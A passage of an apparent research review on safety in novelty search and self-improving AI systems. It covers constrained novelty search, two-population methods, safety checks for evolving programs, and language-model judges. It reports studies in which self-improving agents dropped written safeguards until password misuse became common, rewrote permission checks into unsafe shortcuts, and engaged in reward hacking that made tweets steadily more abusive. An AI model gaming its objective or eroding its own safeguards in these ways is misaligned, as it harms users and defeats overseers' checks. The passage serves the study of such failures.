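The other steps stay the same, so an artifact that fails is very unlikely to enter the archive or become a parent.

Lehman and Stanley found that the method evolved solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or objective-based search on two maze-navigation tasks. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2015), in *Constrained Novelty Search*, attribute the advantage to mazes without outer walls, where plain novelty search explores the space outside. The criteria gave no credit for this behaviour, which had much the same effect as adding outer walls.

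The method has a weakness when few artifacts meet the criteria. If none in the population do, they all score zero, and the search picks parents at random until one passes. Lehman and Stanley anticipated this and suggested starting the search with an artifact known to meet the criteria in the population.

Barring unsafe candidates has a second weakness, even when the search starts well. Researchers who work on constrained optimisation call a zero score for every failure the "death penalty", and object that it throws away whatever was useful in the failures. An artifact that breaks one rule may be sound in every other respect, and its child might break none. The best permitted solutions also often lie at the edge of what the constraints allow. For example, the cheapest machine part that meets a strength requirement is often only just strong enough. A search that discards everything beyond the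 edge explores that region badly, and it may never leave the patch of permitted designs where it began.

### Breeding the failures separately

Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2013), in *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search*, looked for a way to keep the failures without letting them crowd out the successes. Ordinary optimisation can subtract a penalty from a failing candidate's score. With novelty it is unclear what to penalise, because an artifact's score depends on its neighbours. One could mark down the failing artifact, or one could discount its distance to the artifacts that pass. They avoided the problem by never comparing the two groups, an idea they took from an existing genetic algorithm with two populations:

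1. Test every artifact, and put it in the feasible population if it meets the constraints and in the infeasible population if it does not.
2. Score the feasible artifacts for novelty, counting only feasible neighbours and a feasible archive.
3. Score the infeasible artifacts by a different rule.
4. Let each population breed only within itself.
5. Test the children, and move any child that belongs in the other population.

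The two versions of the method differ in step 3. *Feasible-infeasible novelty search* favours the failures that come closest to passing. *Feasible-infeasible dual novelty search* favours those that differ most from other failures, and keeps a second archive for them. In both versions, the populations influence each other only through children that move from one to the other. Liapis and his co-authors also added an *offspring boost*, which lets the feasible population produce half of all the children even when it is the smaller one, so that failures don't crowd out a small number of successes.

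### One generation by hand

Suppose the descriptor b(x) is a single number, a position on a line. Artifacts are permitted only between 0 and 4 and between 12 and 16. An altered copy is at most 3 units from its parent. Of six artifacts, A, B and C are at the permitted positions 0, 1 and 3, and D, E and F are at the forbidden positions 5, 6 and 9. The archive is empty, and the novelty score is the distance to the nearest neighbour (k = 1).

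Under a hard ban, D, E and F score zero. A and B each score 1 and C scores 2, so C is twice as likely as either A or B to become a parent. All the children come from these three, and none can land beyond 6. Children that land on 5 or 6 fail the test and also score zero. Because the gap between the two permitted regions is 8 places wide and no step is longer than 3, the search will never reach the second region.

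With two populations, A, B and C keep their scores but produce only half the children, and D, E and F produce the rest. If the rule favours failures that are close to passing, D does best, because it is 1 place from a permitted region, while E is 2 places away and F is 3. A child of D that moves back a step or two lands in the region the search has already found. If the rule favours novelty, F does best, with a score of 3 against 1 for D and E. A child of F that moves 3 places to the right lands on 12 and is the first artifact in the second region. Its nearest permitted neighbour is at least 8 places away, so it becomes the favourite parent in the next generation.

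### Playable maps

Liapis and his co-authors tested all this on maps for strategy games. A map is a grid of tiles, some passable and some not, with bases where the players start and resources for them to collect. It is playable if every base has a passable route to every other base and to every resource. Their measure of how far a map is from playable is

f = u_b / (B(B − 1)) + u_r / (RB)

where B and R are the numbers of bases and resources, u_b is the number of pairs of bases with no route between them, and u_r is the number of base-resource pairs with no route. A playable map has f = 0. Take a map with two bases and four resources. If the bases are connected but one resource is walled in, two of the eight base-resource pairs have no route, and f = 2/8 = 0.25. If a wall splits the map in half with a base and two resources on each side, then f = 1/2 + 4/8 = 1.

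The 2015 experiments used maps of three sizes. Of a million maps generated at random, about 30,000 were playable at 64 tiles, 852 at 144 tiles and 10 at 256 tiles. Playable 144-tile maps were hard to find partly because each needed four bases. The researchers ran each method 50 times, with a population of 100 for 100 generations. They used the share of tiles on which two maps differ both to score novelty and to measure the diversity of the playable maps left at the end. The table gives the number of runs that found any playable map, followed by that diversity, for searches that made new maps mainly by splicing two parents together.

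| Method | Small maps | Medium maps | Large maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain novelty search | 50 runs, 0.523 | 50 runs, 0.192 | 34 runs, 0.000 |
| Hard ban on failures | 50 runs, 0.402 | 43 runs, 0.299 | 7 runs, 0.176 |
| Failures bred towards playability | 50 runs, 0.467 | 50 runs, 0.418 | 50 runs, 0.361 |
| Failures bred for novelty | 50 runs, 0.523 | 50 runs, 0.481 | 30 runs, 0.293 |

Plain novelty search found playable maps on the larger grids but then lost them, because its score did not favour them. On medium maps, it ended with about one playable map in a population of 100. The hard ban on unplayable maps ended with about 95 when it found any, but these were more alike than the maps from either method that bred the unplayable maps in a second population. On large maps, breeding that second population towards playability was the only method that succeeded in every run, and it found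 its first playable map after 8.5 generations on average. Breeding it for novelty took about 60 generations in the runs where it succeeded. This method did best on medium maps, where the researchers think it reached separate pockets of playable maps that the other methods missed.

So the two-population methods do best when permitted artifacts are rare or scattered, and which of them does best depends on whether it is harder to find the first permitted artifact or to find others far from it. The results changed when the researchers put one hand-made playable map into the initial population. Breeding failures for novelty then gave the most diverse large maps, with a diversity of 0.431, against 0.360 for breeding failures towards playability and 0.274 for the hard ban.

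How the search makes its variants matters as much. When the researchers dropped splicing and instead changed between 5% and 20% of a single parent's tiles, every method found playable maps in all 50 runs at every size. The hard ban then reached a diversity of 0.540 on large maps, about the same as the 0.544 and 0.523 of the two-population methods. With this kind of change and populations of only 20, the ban did better than its rivals, which had too few feasible maps to work with. Part of the high diversity may come from the measure, because comparing maps tile by tile gives higher scores to any operator that changes many tiles. Liapis and his co-authors conclude that no method is best in general. Their results undercut the idea that a hard ban must hurt the search, since a decent starting point and a suitable way of making variants removed much of the difference between methods.

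### Two populations that set each other's condition

In the methods so far, a designer writes the criterion and an algorithm rewards novelty among the artifacts that pass. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, dropped the reward for novelty. They evolved mazes alongside agents that navigate them, and gave each population a criterion that depends on the other. As *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes it, to qualify, an agent must solve at least one maze in the current population, and a maze must be solved by at least one agent. The algorithm makes altered copies of both, tests agents on mazes, and lets those that qualify reproduce. It uses no behaviour descriptor or archive.

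A single run produced a wide range of increasingly complex mazes, and agents that solved them in different ways. Each new maze gives agents an opportunity that the old mazes did not, and each new agent makes other mazes solvable. This satisfies the second of Soros and Stanley's conditions. It is also the best evidence that a constraint can drive a search as well as restrict it, because selection depended only on the two criteria. Brant and Stanley claim only that this is a step towards open-endedness.

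Current systems apply the idea to language models. *AC/DC*, the system in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), merges existing models to create new ones while evolving tasks for them. One filter removes models that produce incoherent text, which could otherwise survive by matching a correct answer by chance. Another removes tasks that no model in the population can solve. These filters test whether a model or task works at all, but not whether it does harm.

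### When the condition is safety

An agent meets these criteria once it has solved one maze, and a Chromarian once it has planted itself in one suitable spot. Safety concerns everything an artifact will do, so no finite number of harmless trials can establish it. Playability in maps comes closest to a condition of this kind, because every base must reach everything, but a map has only a few hundred tiles and a short program can check every route. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for automated checks on whether a change to an AI agent is an improvement. An exact check is impossible in general, much as Rice's theorem would suggest, but when the tests are bounded and the number of proposals is finite, trying everything will accept every improvement and nothing else. Harm from software usually depends on situations that arise after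 the test, so a designer has to settle for a check that makes mistakes.

Over an endless run those mistakes add up. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) gives two conditions a check must meet for a search to keep improving at bounded risk. The probabilities of wrongly accepting an unsafe change must have a finite sum over all steps, and the probabilities of accepting a good change must have an infinite one. A constant error rate violates the first condition, so the check would have to become more accurate as the search proceeds.

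A program that correctly passes a safety check can become unsafe when the rules change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, had language models repeatedly rewrite programs that check permissions to make them more efficient. One shortcut was to store a decision to allow an action and reuse it until the user's access token changed. This passed every test. Then the researchers added a rule that let someone higher up withdraw permission without changing the token, and the shortcut began to let forbidden actions through. Of 48 searches that used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating the archive, 22 kept selecting an unsafe program because of its old score, even though the archive contained a correct one. When the researchers rescored the stored programs under the new rule, all 48 searches selected programs that were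 correct on the original tests, though 3 of these programs were still unsafe on a separate set.

Checking candidates only when they enter the archive is not enough if the meaning of "unsafe" can change, because the whole archive needs rechecking after each change. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (Sheth and colleagues, 2025) suggests guidelines that evolve with the system, which would make old passes invalid. Zhang, Wang and their co-authors also separated the check on parents from the check on the program that runs. In 72 histories, rechecking only the parents left 22 unsafe programs running at the end, the same number as with no rechecking. Rechecking only the program that runs left none that were unsafe on the original tests, even when the parent was unsafe. This suggests that a ban on unsafe parents is not sufficient protection if the search also puts its products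 to use.

Another rule has to cover cases where no candidate passes the test. In a pure search, the run stops. A system that is also doing work commonly keeps its current program when every proposed replacement fails, which leaves that program running even after it has failed the test itself. Going back to the original program, or pausing, avoided this in the same experiments.

A pass-or-fail condition also does not measure how comfortably an artifact passes. This suits open-ended search, because everything above the line is left free, but in safety engineering the distance from the line matters. For example, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, gave an AI agent notes containing several people's passwords and four written safeguards against using the wrong one. With the model they used, either of two safeguards was enough alone, so deleting one of these did almost no observable harm.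 They defined the *margin* as the smallest number of safeguards whose deletion raises the rate of harm above 5%. In one run, the system accepted a new version only if it solved more tasks and showed no new harm on any harm test in its batch. It accepted three deletions in a row, and the margin fell from 2 to 1. The final version misused passwords in 2.5% of runs under the original model and in 57.5% under a weaker one.

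Most of these runs were controlled experiments in which a program proposed one deletion per round, so they show what such a test lets through but little about how often agents drop safeguards on their own. Two remedies worked. One kept the search from editing the safety text. The other retested each new version with each remaining safeguard removed in turn, which in effect made a margin part of the minimal criterion.

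Storing thousands of unplayable game maps does no harm, but if the infeasible population in a two-population method consists of unsafe software or dangerous molecules, the search keeps those artifacts and breeds from them. The version that rewards novelty among the failures would search for new ways of being unsafe and archive the most distinctive ones. A group that planned to publish its full archive, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers did, could hardly publish that one. A search with a hard ban also produces unsafe artifacts, because it must create and test a child before rejecting it, but it does not breed from them.

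Breeding unsafe candidates towards safety is the milder option, but it requires a measure of how unsafe each artifact is, like the count of missing routes on a map. It also steers the search to the edge of the permitted region by design. Although a map that has only just become playable is as playable as any other, an artifact that has only just passed an imperfect safety test may be the kind that the test misclassifies.

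Unsafe parents may also be less useful when a language model writes the variants. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared two ways of repairing 42 failed programs. Asking the model to edit the original safe program restored safety more often than asking it to edit the failed one, though the advantage varied between models. A random mutation can make only a small change to its parent, so a search may have to pass through unsafe programs to reach a distant safe one. A language model can rewrite a whole program at once, so it may reach the same design directly from a safe parent. However, the experiment measured repair on known tasks and did not test whether a search using only safe parents finds designs as distant as a search that also uses unsafe ones.

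## The view that safety should be part of how novelty is measured

Banning unsafe candidates doesn't change the novelty score, which still rises with distance in every direction. The search therefore keeps producing candidates in dangerous directions, and the ban has to exclude them all. Some researchers would rather change the score so that dangerous differences add little or nothing to it. Sheth and colleagues call for novelty measures that account for how close an artifact is to a safety constraint as well as how far it is from past artifacts, but they give no formula. The closest experiments come mostly from robotics, where researchers train one controller to perform many different behaviours.

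### Subtracting a penalty for risk

The simplest change is to subtract a penalty:

score(x) = ρ(x) − λ × r(x)

Here ρ(x) is the usual novelty score, r(x) is an estimate of risk between 0 and 1, and λ is a weight the designer sets. Unlike a ban, this lets a slightly risky artifact survive if it is new enough, which may save some stepping stones.

A fixed weight on risk becomes less effective as the search goes on. Suppose the weight λ is 5. Early in the search, a harmless candidate with a novelty of 3 scores 3, while a candidate with a novelty of 6 and a risk of 0.9 scores 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, so the harmless one wins. Later, the archive has filled with harmless artifacts, and the next harmless candidate has a novelty of only 1. The risky region is still unexplored, so the risky candidate still scores 1.5 and now wins. The penalty can never exceed λ, so a large enough lead in novelty always outweighs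 it.

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, tested a reward of nearly this form, except that they added a learned preference instead of subtracting a risk:

reward = α × preference + diversity

The diversity term rewards the controller for moving far, and in a different direction for each behaviour. The preference term comes from a neural network trained on pairs of recorded movements, each pair labelled with the movement a person prefers.

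In one test, an agent moved around a simulated circular room with four hazardous areas. An agent that learned from diversity alone covered the whole room, including the hazards. With the preference term, the agent avoided the hazards and still covered the safe areas well, though coverage fell as α rose. A second controller then used the learned behaviours to reach random goals without any information about hazards. With the preference term, it reached 98.5% of the goals with an average hazard cost of 6.7, compared with 99.5% and 12.0 when the behaviours came from diversity alone. A rival method that first satisfied the preference and then sought variety had a lower hazard cost of 3.9, but reached only 68.9% of the goals.

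Hussonnois and colleagues prefer to learn the risk from people because a person watching the training can object to a danger that nobody listed in advance. Their experiments hardly test this advantage, since a fixed formula stood in for the person in nearly all of them. In the one test with human judgements, the researchers themselves made 1,400 comparisons in about an hour. The amount of feedback also matters, since with only 40 comparisons the method did about as badly on safety as training for diversity alone.

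An algorithm can also adjust the weight during the search. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, did this with a four-legged robot that learned a range of gaits in five hours of real-world training. Their training objective has the form

(1 − λ) × (terms for reward and for matching a chosen gait) − λ × C

where C is the predicted cost of entering unsafe states, and a neural network sets λ between 0 and 1 for each situation. When the predicted cost is too high, λ rises towards 1 and everything except safety drops out, so variety can't outweigh risk. The system also never adds an unsafe state to its store of behaviours. However, the designers had to define the safe states by hand, as those in which the robot stays upright. Grillotti and colleagues list learning that boundary from data among the remaining challenges. Their main results concern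 variety and recovery from damage, so they give little evidence on how well the safety term worked.

*Trajectory First* (2025) compared an automatically set weight with a hand-tuned one in a form of novelty search, and the automatic weight led to higher returns on one task, pressing a button. The constraint was on task performance rather than safety, but the result suggests that designers don't have to guess the weight.

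### Counting only harmless differences

A designer can also leave dangerous features out of the behaviour descriptor. Let b_H(x) be the descriptor with only the features that the designer considers harmless. The search then computes the novelty score with b_H(x) in place of b(x), so two artifacts that differ only in a dangerous feature count as identical. Researchers also narrow the comparison for reasons other than safety. *Let CSP Be Your ANCHOR* (2026), which describes a search for new crystals, compares each crystal only with others of the same chemical formula, so the score reflects only differences in structure.

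Leaving a feature out of the novelty measure removes the direct reward for varying it, but the feature can still vary. Suppose a designer scores robots only on where they stop, not on how hard they push. A robot that breaks through a wall can stop where no robot has stopped before, so the score indirectly rewards force.

An earlier method by Hussonnois and his co-authors, *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023), had a similar weakness. It restricted variety to the regions of an environment that people preferred. In the room with four hazards, it found a varied set of safe destinations, but the agent reached some of them in ways that violated the preference. The researchers' later method therefore scores the whole movement, not just where it ends.

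### Staying near known safe behaviour

Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting exploration to a neighbourhood around behaviours already known to be safe. Call these behaviours *anchors*, and let R be the greatest distance allowed from an anchor. One way to write the rule is

score(x) = ρ(x) if some anchor lies within distance R of x, and 0 if none does.

The result depends on whether the anchors can move. Take a single fixed anchor, and an archive that accepts an artifact only if its descriptor is at least δ away from every earlier entry. Draw a ball of radius δ/2 around each entry. These balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + δ/2 around the anchor. With d features in the descriptor, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the number of entries N satisfies

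N ≤ ((R + δ/2) / (δ/2))^d = (1 + 2R/δ)^d.

For R = 10, δ = 1 and d = 2, the limit is 21² = 441 entries. Once the archive is full, no artifact can be both permitted and new. Reducing δ to 0.1 raises the limit to 40,401, but the archive then accepts entries that are more alike.

Adding features to the descriptor raises the limit much faster. The limit is 9,261 with three features and about 17 trillion with ten, which is more than any search could exhaust. These are only upper limits, and adding features does not itself create behaviours. When Lehman and Stanley lengthened their maze descriptor from 2 numbers to 400, the robots still had the same maze to explore. The limit disappears only if the descriptor can gain features as artifacts grow, for instance one for each function in a program.

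But a richer descriptor also makes nearness to the anchor a weaker guarantee. With 400 features, a candidate that differs from the anchor by 0.5 in every feature is 10 away, and so is one that differs by 10 in a single feature, such as force. If each new function adds a feature, a program that gains a function for sending emails may be no further from the anchor than one that gains a function for rounding numbers.

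With moving anchors, each accepted artifact becomes an anchor for later ones. The search no longer runs out of space, but it is also no longer confined. After n steps of length e, it can be n × e from where it started. Whether this is safe depends on the test for acceptance. If the test only checks that an artifact is close to the previous anchor, small errors add up. This is how the agent in Liu and Long's experiment lost its password safeguards, through three deletions that each passed the test.

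The rule guarantees safety if the designer knows how quickly harm can change with distance. Suppose an anchor has a harm of 0.002, the threshold is 0.01, and harm changes by at most 0.0008 per unit of distance. Every artifact within (0.01 − 0.002)/0.0008 = 10 units of the anchor is then acceptable. If the anchor moves 10 units and its harm isn't measured again, another step of 10 units could reach a harm of 0.018. If the designer measures each new anchor, the permitted distance shrinks as harm nears the threshold, so an anchor with a harm of 0.009 allows a step of only 1.25 units. But harm may not change gradually. The light, slow robot that dragged itself along with a steel cable would be close to safe robots in weight and speed, yet far more dangerous.

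### Budgets for each step

Sheth and colleagues also propose budgets on complexity or novelty, which limit how much successive artifacts can differ. Their aim is to keep the search at a pace that people can follow, and to stop failures compounding over a long run. If c(x) measures complexity, for instance in lines of code, a budget could take the form

dist(b(x), b(parent)) ≤ B and c(x) − c(parent) ≤ K

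where B and K are the most that one step may add.

A limit on each step slows the search but does not limit how far it can go. If K is 50 lines of code, a lineage can still add 4,000 lines over 80 generations. A search with many lineages can produce more code in a day than its overseers can read, so a budget meant to protect oversight would also have to cap the total change per day. A cap on the complexity of any one artifact, by contrast, would break Soros and Stanley's condition that size and complexity have no built-in limit.

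A small change, such as a one-line edit that disables a permission check, can also have a large effect. A limit on step size can trap a search that generates new artifacts only from permitted ones, as in the earlier example of two permitted regions separated by a wide gap.

Sheth and colleagues would balance novelty against safety differently for each application. They accept more novelty in art and games, where failures matter less, and advise slower, more conservative exploration in drug discovery and medical diagnosis.

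### Selective discovery

Even a perfect score doesn't help if testing an artifact causes the harm, as when a robot damages itself during the test. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed two benchmarks for what they call *selective discovery*, the problem of finding the good parts of a search space without ever evaluating a catastrophic artifact.

The more ambitious benchmark uses the "innovation engine" of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, a MAP-Elites map of images scored by a classifier. The search receives a list of wanted cells and a list of forbidden cells. It must fill the wanted cells with high-scoring images without ever producing a high-scoring image for a forbidden cell. The designer controls which images become parents. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using relationships in meaning between cells, so a search might breed less often from cells whose subjects resemble a forbidden one. In the simpler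 benchmark, a novelty search must find as many new robot controllers as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

Six years later, neither benchmark seems to have a published implementation, although a version under another name would be easy to miss. Parts of a solution exist. *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding* (2021) describes a search for card-game decks in which a neural network, trained on past evaluations, predicts each new deck's score and place in the map. The search explores these predictions between rounds of real evaluation. A similar network could screen out candidates that seem likely to land in a forbidden cell. But it learns from evaluated examples, and a search that has obeyed the rule has none from those cells.

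*Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) describes what may be the closest working system, which controls simulated machines. Before each action, a version of MAP-Elites tries 100 small controllers in a learned model of the machine, looking ten steps ahead. It keeps the controller with the lowest predicted safety cost in each cell and breeds only from controllers with a predicted cost of zero. The system then carries out the best controller's first action on the machine.

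Paolo and colleagues compared this with ordinary MAP-Elites planning on two tasks. In one, a pendulum had to swing upright without passing through a forbidden range of angles. The safe version spent 0.6% of its time in that range, compared with 3.0% for the ordinary version, although the margins of error on these figures were wide. The safe version also earned a higher reward. In the other task, a jointed arm earned more reward the higher it reached, but the area above a certain height was unsafe. The safe version reduced unsafe time from 25.6% to 1.1%, but its average reward was also lower, at 1.64 compared with 2.12.

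The system therefore greatly reduced unsafe behaviour but did not meet selective discovery's requirement to eliminate it. It began with random actions to collect data for its model, and it needed a formula for the safety cost. A simpler planner that tried random sequences of actions in the model was about as safe, so the model's predictions seem to have mattered more than the map. The map also lasts for only one decision, whereas an open-ended search builds a permanent archive.

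### What safe exploration methods assume

Sheth and colleagues point to three existing techniques for rejecting or penalising unsafe behaviour during a search, all from work on machines that must learn without causing damage.

*Confidence bounds* use a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to estimate the harm of an untested artifact from the results for similar ones, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. The search tests a candidate only if even a pessimistic estimate of its harm is acceptable. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the pessimistic estimate is the predicted harm plus two standard deviations. A candidate with a predicted harm of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.002 comes to 0.008 and may be tested. One with a lower predicted harm of 0.003 but a standard deviation of 0.005 comes to 0.013 and may not. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*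 (2025) uses a test of this kind, which requires a state to be safe by a set margin and to be safe with at least a set probability under the model. Confidence bounds assume that similar artifacts do similar harm and that the search starts from something known to be safe. They also conflict with novelty search, because the model is usually least certain far from tested artifacts, where the novelty score is highest.

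*Reachability analysis* works out which situations lead unavoidably to harm and puts them in a forbidden set. A car that is 50 metres from a wall and needs 60 metres to stop is already in that set, although it has not crashed yet. The calculation requires an accurate model of how the system behaves and a definition of the unsafe states. Engineers may have both for a vehicle, but nobody has either for a program that gives people advice.

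A *shield* is a separate program that checks each action and blocks the unsafe ones, so it needs a rule that identifies them. Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Cohorts for Safe Open-Ended Exploration with Runtime Constraint Memory*, applied the idea to groups of language-model agents in which one agent makes unusual proposals and another checks each proposed action before it runs. In a small simulated environment, the checker stopped every unsafe action. The system also turned failures into rules that later groups inherited, and the average number of unsafe attempts fell from 10.2 in the first generation to 1.1 in the second and 0.05 by the fifth. This is weak evidence about open-ended search, because a group that repeats its predecessors' mistakes less often could still make new ones, and the human operator set the boundaries beforehand.

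### A language model that scores safety

These methods all need a formula or a measurement for harm. For text and other complex artifacts, Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could estimate novelty and risk instead. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, put such a judge inside an evolutionary loop. The name stands for LLM-based Constraint Optimization. Its target is *in-context reward hacking*, in which a model that keeps revising its work to raise a score does more and more harm along the way. An agent that rewrites tweets to attract attention, for example, may make them steadily more abusive. At each step, the agent should choose the action a that maximises

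r(a, s) − e(a, s)

where s is the current situation, r is progress towards the goal and e is harmful side effects. This has the same form as risk-penalised novelty, with task progress in place of novelty. The system approximates it in five stages:

1. The language model lists safety constraints for the task and adds them to its instructions.
2. It generates several candidate outputs or actions, five by default.
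3. A judge scores each candidate's safety. For tweets, the judge is Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. For tasks that use software tools, it is the language model GPT-4o.
4. The first model combines good candidates and rewrites poor ones.
5. GPT-4o picks the candidate that best balances safety and usefulness. If every candidate breaks the constraints, the system stops.

Wan and colleagues compared the system with an unprotected agent and with a simple prompt that told the model to put safety first. The table shows the share of tweet sequences that grew more toxic over time and the share of tool tasks in which the agent behaved unsafely.

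| Model | More toxic: unprotected | More toxic: safety prompt | More toxic: LCO | Unsafe: unprotected | Unsafe: safety prompt | Unsafe: LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 42.1% | 46.2% | 31.7% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 70.0% | 36.7% | 22.2% | 16.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 35.0% | 42.9% | 21.5% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 70.0% | 52.6% | 33.1% | 14.6% | 6.3% |

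LCO beat the unprotected agent in every comparison, and its helpfulness scores on the tool tasks stayed close to the unprotected agent's. The simple prompt did better than LCO on tweets with GPT-3.5 and Qwen, and matched it on tool tasks with GPT-3.5. The size of LCO's benefit is uncertain, because its unsafe rates were 2.1% for GPT-3.5 and 0.7% for GPT-4 in a separate test of the system's parts, but 7.0% for both models in the main results.

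The list of constraints seems to account for much of the gain in safety. On tweets with GPT-4, the list alone reduced the share of sequences that grew more toxic to 41.7%, while the evolutionary stages alone reduced it only to 60.5%. The evaluation also used judges similar to those in the loop. Perspective both scored the candidates and measured the final toxicity, and GPT-4 checked for the unsafe behaviour that GPT-4o had helped filter out. In a check against human labels, GPT-4o chose the right action 92.5% of the time.

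LCO is not an open-ended search, since it has no archive or novelty score and runs only one round of evolution per decision. Wan and colleagues tried more rounds and found no consistent gain. With GPT-4, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6% to 0% and then rose to 4%.

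## The view that a model of human interest can steer the search

In LCO, a language model judges whether an action does harm. Other researchers use language models to judge whether an artifact is interesting, and use those judgments to choose what an open-ended search tries next. They mainly want to keep the search from producing endless small variations. Some also see a safety benefit, because a search guided by human interest may keep to things people can understand.

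### Why a formula for interest fails

Hand-written measures of novelty reward differences that people consider trivial. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that learns to kick a ball into a goal at slightly different positions, each of which counts as a new task, in an endless list. One common filter is *learning progress*, the change in an agent's success rate during training, which is low for tasks that the agent has mastered or cannot learn. But this filter keeps all the ball-kicking variations, because the robot can improve at each one.

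Writing a better formula may not help, because a search that optimises a formula tends to find artifacts that score well without having the quality the formula was meant to measure, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. If the formula counted the objects in a scene, for example, the search could fill its scenes with identical boxes.

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune (2023) proposed using a foundation model, rather than a formula, to judge what is interesting. They argue that people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on that writing has already learned human ideas of interest. They call a foundation model used this way a *model of interestingness*.

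### How OMNI picks the next task

OMNI decides what a learning agent should practise:

1. The system measures the agent's success rate and learning progress on each task.
2. It gives a language model the tasks that the agent already does well.
3. The language model sorts other tasks into interesting and boring ones, given what the agent can already do.
4. The system picks the next task at random, with a probability proportional to

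learning progress × w

where w is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one.

Suppose an agent could practise 10 interesting tasks and 1,000 trivial variations, all with the same learning progress. Without the language model, the interesting tasks would get about 1% of practice sessions (10 of every 1,010). With it, each variation has a thousandth of the weight of an interesting task, so the interesting tasks get 91% of sessions (10 of every 11). A task that the model wrongly classifies as boring still gets an occasional try, because its weight is not zero.

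Zhang, Lehman and colleagues tested this by having agents practise in three simulated domains that people had designed beforehand. OMNI did better than either picking tasks at random or using learning progress alone.

### OMNI-EPIC writes its own tasks

OMNI-EPIC removes much of that restriction by having a language model write the code for each new task, including the simulated world and the reward. Faldor and colleagues used it to train a simulated R2D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, which could drive forwards and backwards, turn and jump. The archive holds tasks, each one a description in English with its code. Each round works as follows:

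1. The system picks a task at random from the archive and retrieves the most similar ones, five that the robot learned and five that it failed.
2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, reads these and proposes a new task that the robot could learn and that is novel, useful to humans, or creative.
3. Claude 3 Opus writes the code. If the code fails to run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
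4. A second model, GPT-4o, compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and answers yes or no to whether it is interesting. After a no, the system discards the task and starts another round.
5. The robot trains on the task, starting from what it learned on the most similar task it has solved.
6. A short program checks whether the robot succeeded. After a failure, a model revises the task, for instance by making the world simpler. If the robot still fails, the task enters the archive as a failure.

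Under GPT-4o's instructions, a task is interesting if it is novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy, or useful to humans.

To see how far the ideas would spread, Faldor and colleagues ran 200 rounds without training the robot, assuming that it succeeded every time. The run began with crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal, none of which involved moving obstacles or machinery. The system later proposed tasks with moving platforms, levers that open doors, and a building site where the robot sorts debris while avoiding a bulldozer.

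Faldor and colleagues then compared the full system with a version that had no archive and a version that had no model of interestingness. They placed all the tasks on a two-dimensional map based on their descriptions and code, and counted how many cells each version filled. The full system filled the most, and they report the difference as statistically significant (p < 0.05). But with only three runs per version, the exact form of the test they used can't give a p-value below 0.05, however large the difference, so the result is suggestive at best.

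Five shorter runs per version did include training. They were scored by the number of tasks that the robot learned and that a foundation model rated as interesting, and the full system again did best. This comparison somewhat favours the full system, because the measure depends on the same kind of judgement that steers it.

In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected only 1. Most of the steering therefore seems to happen when Claude 3 Opus proposes a task. The experiments cannot separate the effect of requesting interesting tasks from that of GPT-4o's check, because the version without a model of interestingness dropped both. Interest alone was also not enough, since the robot learned none of the tasks in the run where the researchers removed everything about learnability from the proposal instructions.

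In the human evaluation, fifty participants watched videos of the robot and said whether it had completed its task. Their answers matched the automatic success check 72.7% of the time, but nobody asked them whether the tasks were interesting. The figures also date from 2024 and come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. Using a model to judge interest has not become standard in open-ended search, since the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents do not use a judge of interest.

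### A model that rates quality and kind

A quality-diversity search such as MAP-Elites needs a measure of quality and a descriptor that says which cell an artifact belongs in. Neither is easy to write for a poem. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, had a language model supply both. In one test, the search produced short stories about a spy and a politician:

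1. The system picks a story from the grid and puts it in a prompt, and a language model writes a new story in the same vein.
2. Another language model answers yes or no to whether the result is a good story on the topic. The more probable the model makes "yes", the higher the story's quality score.
3. The same model says whether the story is closer to romance or to horror, and the probabilities of the two answers decide its cell.
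4. The story competes for that cell by the usual MAP-Elites rule.

The search ran five times on each topic, for 2,000 rounds each time. It beat all the simpler methods on the *QD score*, which adds up the quality of the best text in every cell, but that score depended on the language model's own ratings. Bradley, Dai and colleagues therefore also had people rate a sample of the texts. The raters were team members and some of their colleagues, and they did not know which method had produced each text. The table gives averages over three tests, two with stories and one with opinions about eating vegetables.

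| Method | QD score from human ratings | Average human rating | Agreement between model and humans | Agreement between two humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt every time | 0.767 | 4.133 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| Same examples, shuffled | 0.696 | 3.500 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Growing pool of examples, unfiltered | 0.606 | 3.300 | 0.733 | 0.600 |
| Pool of highest-rated texts only | 0.650 | 3.533 | 0.633 | 0.733 |
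| Quality-diversity through AI feedback | 0.772 | 3.900 | 0.833 | 0.800 |

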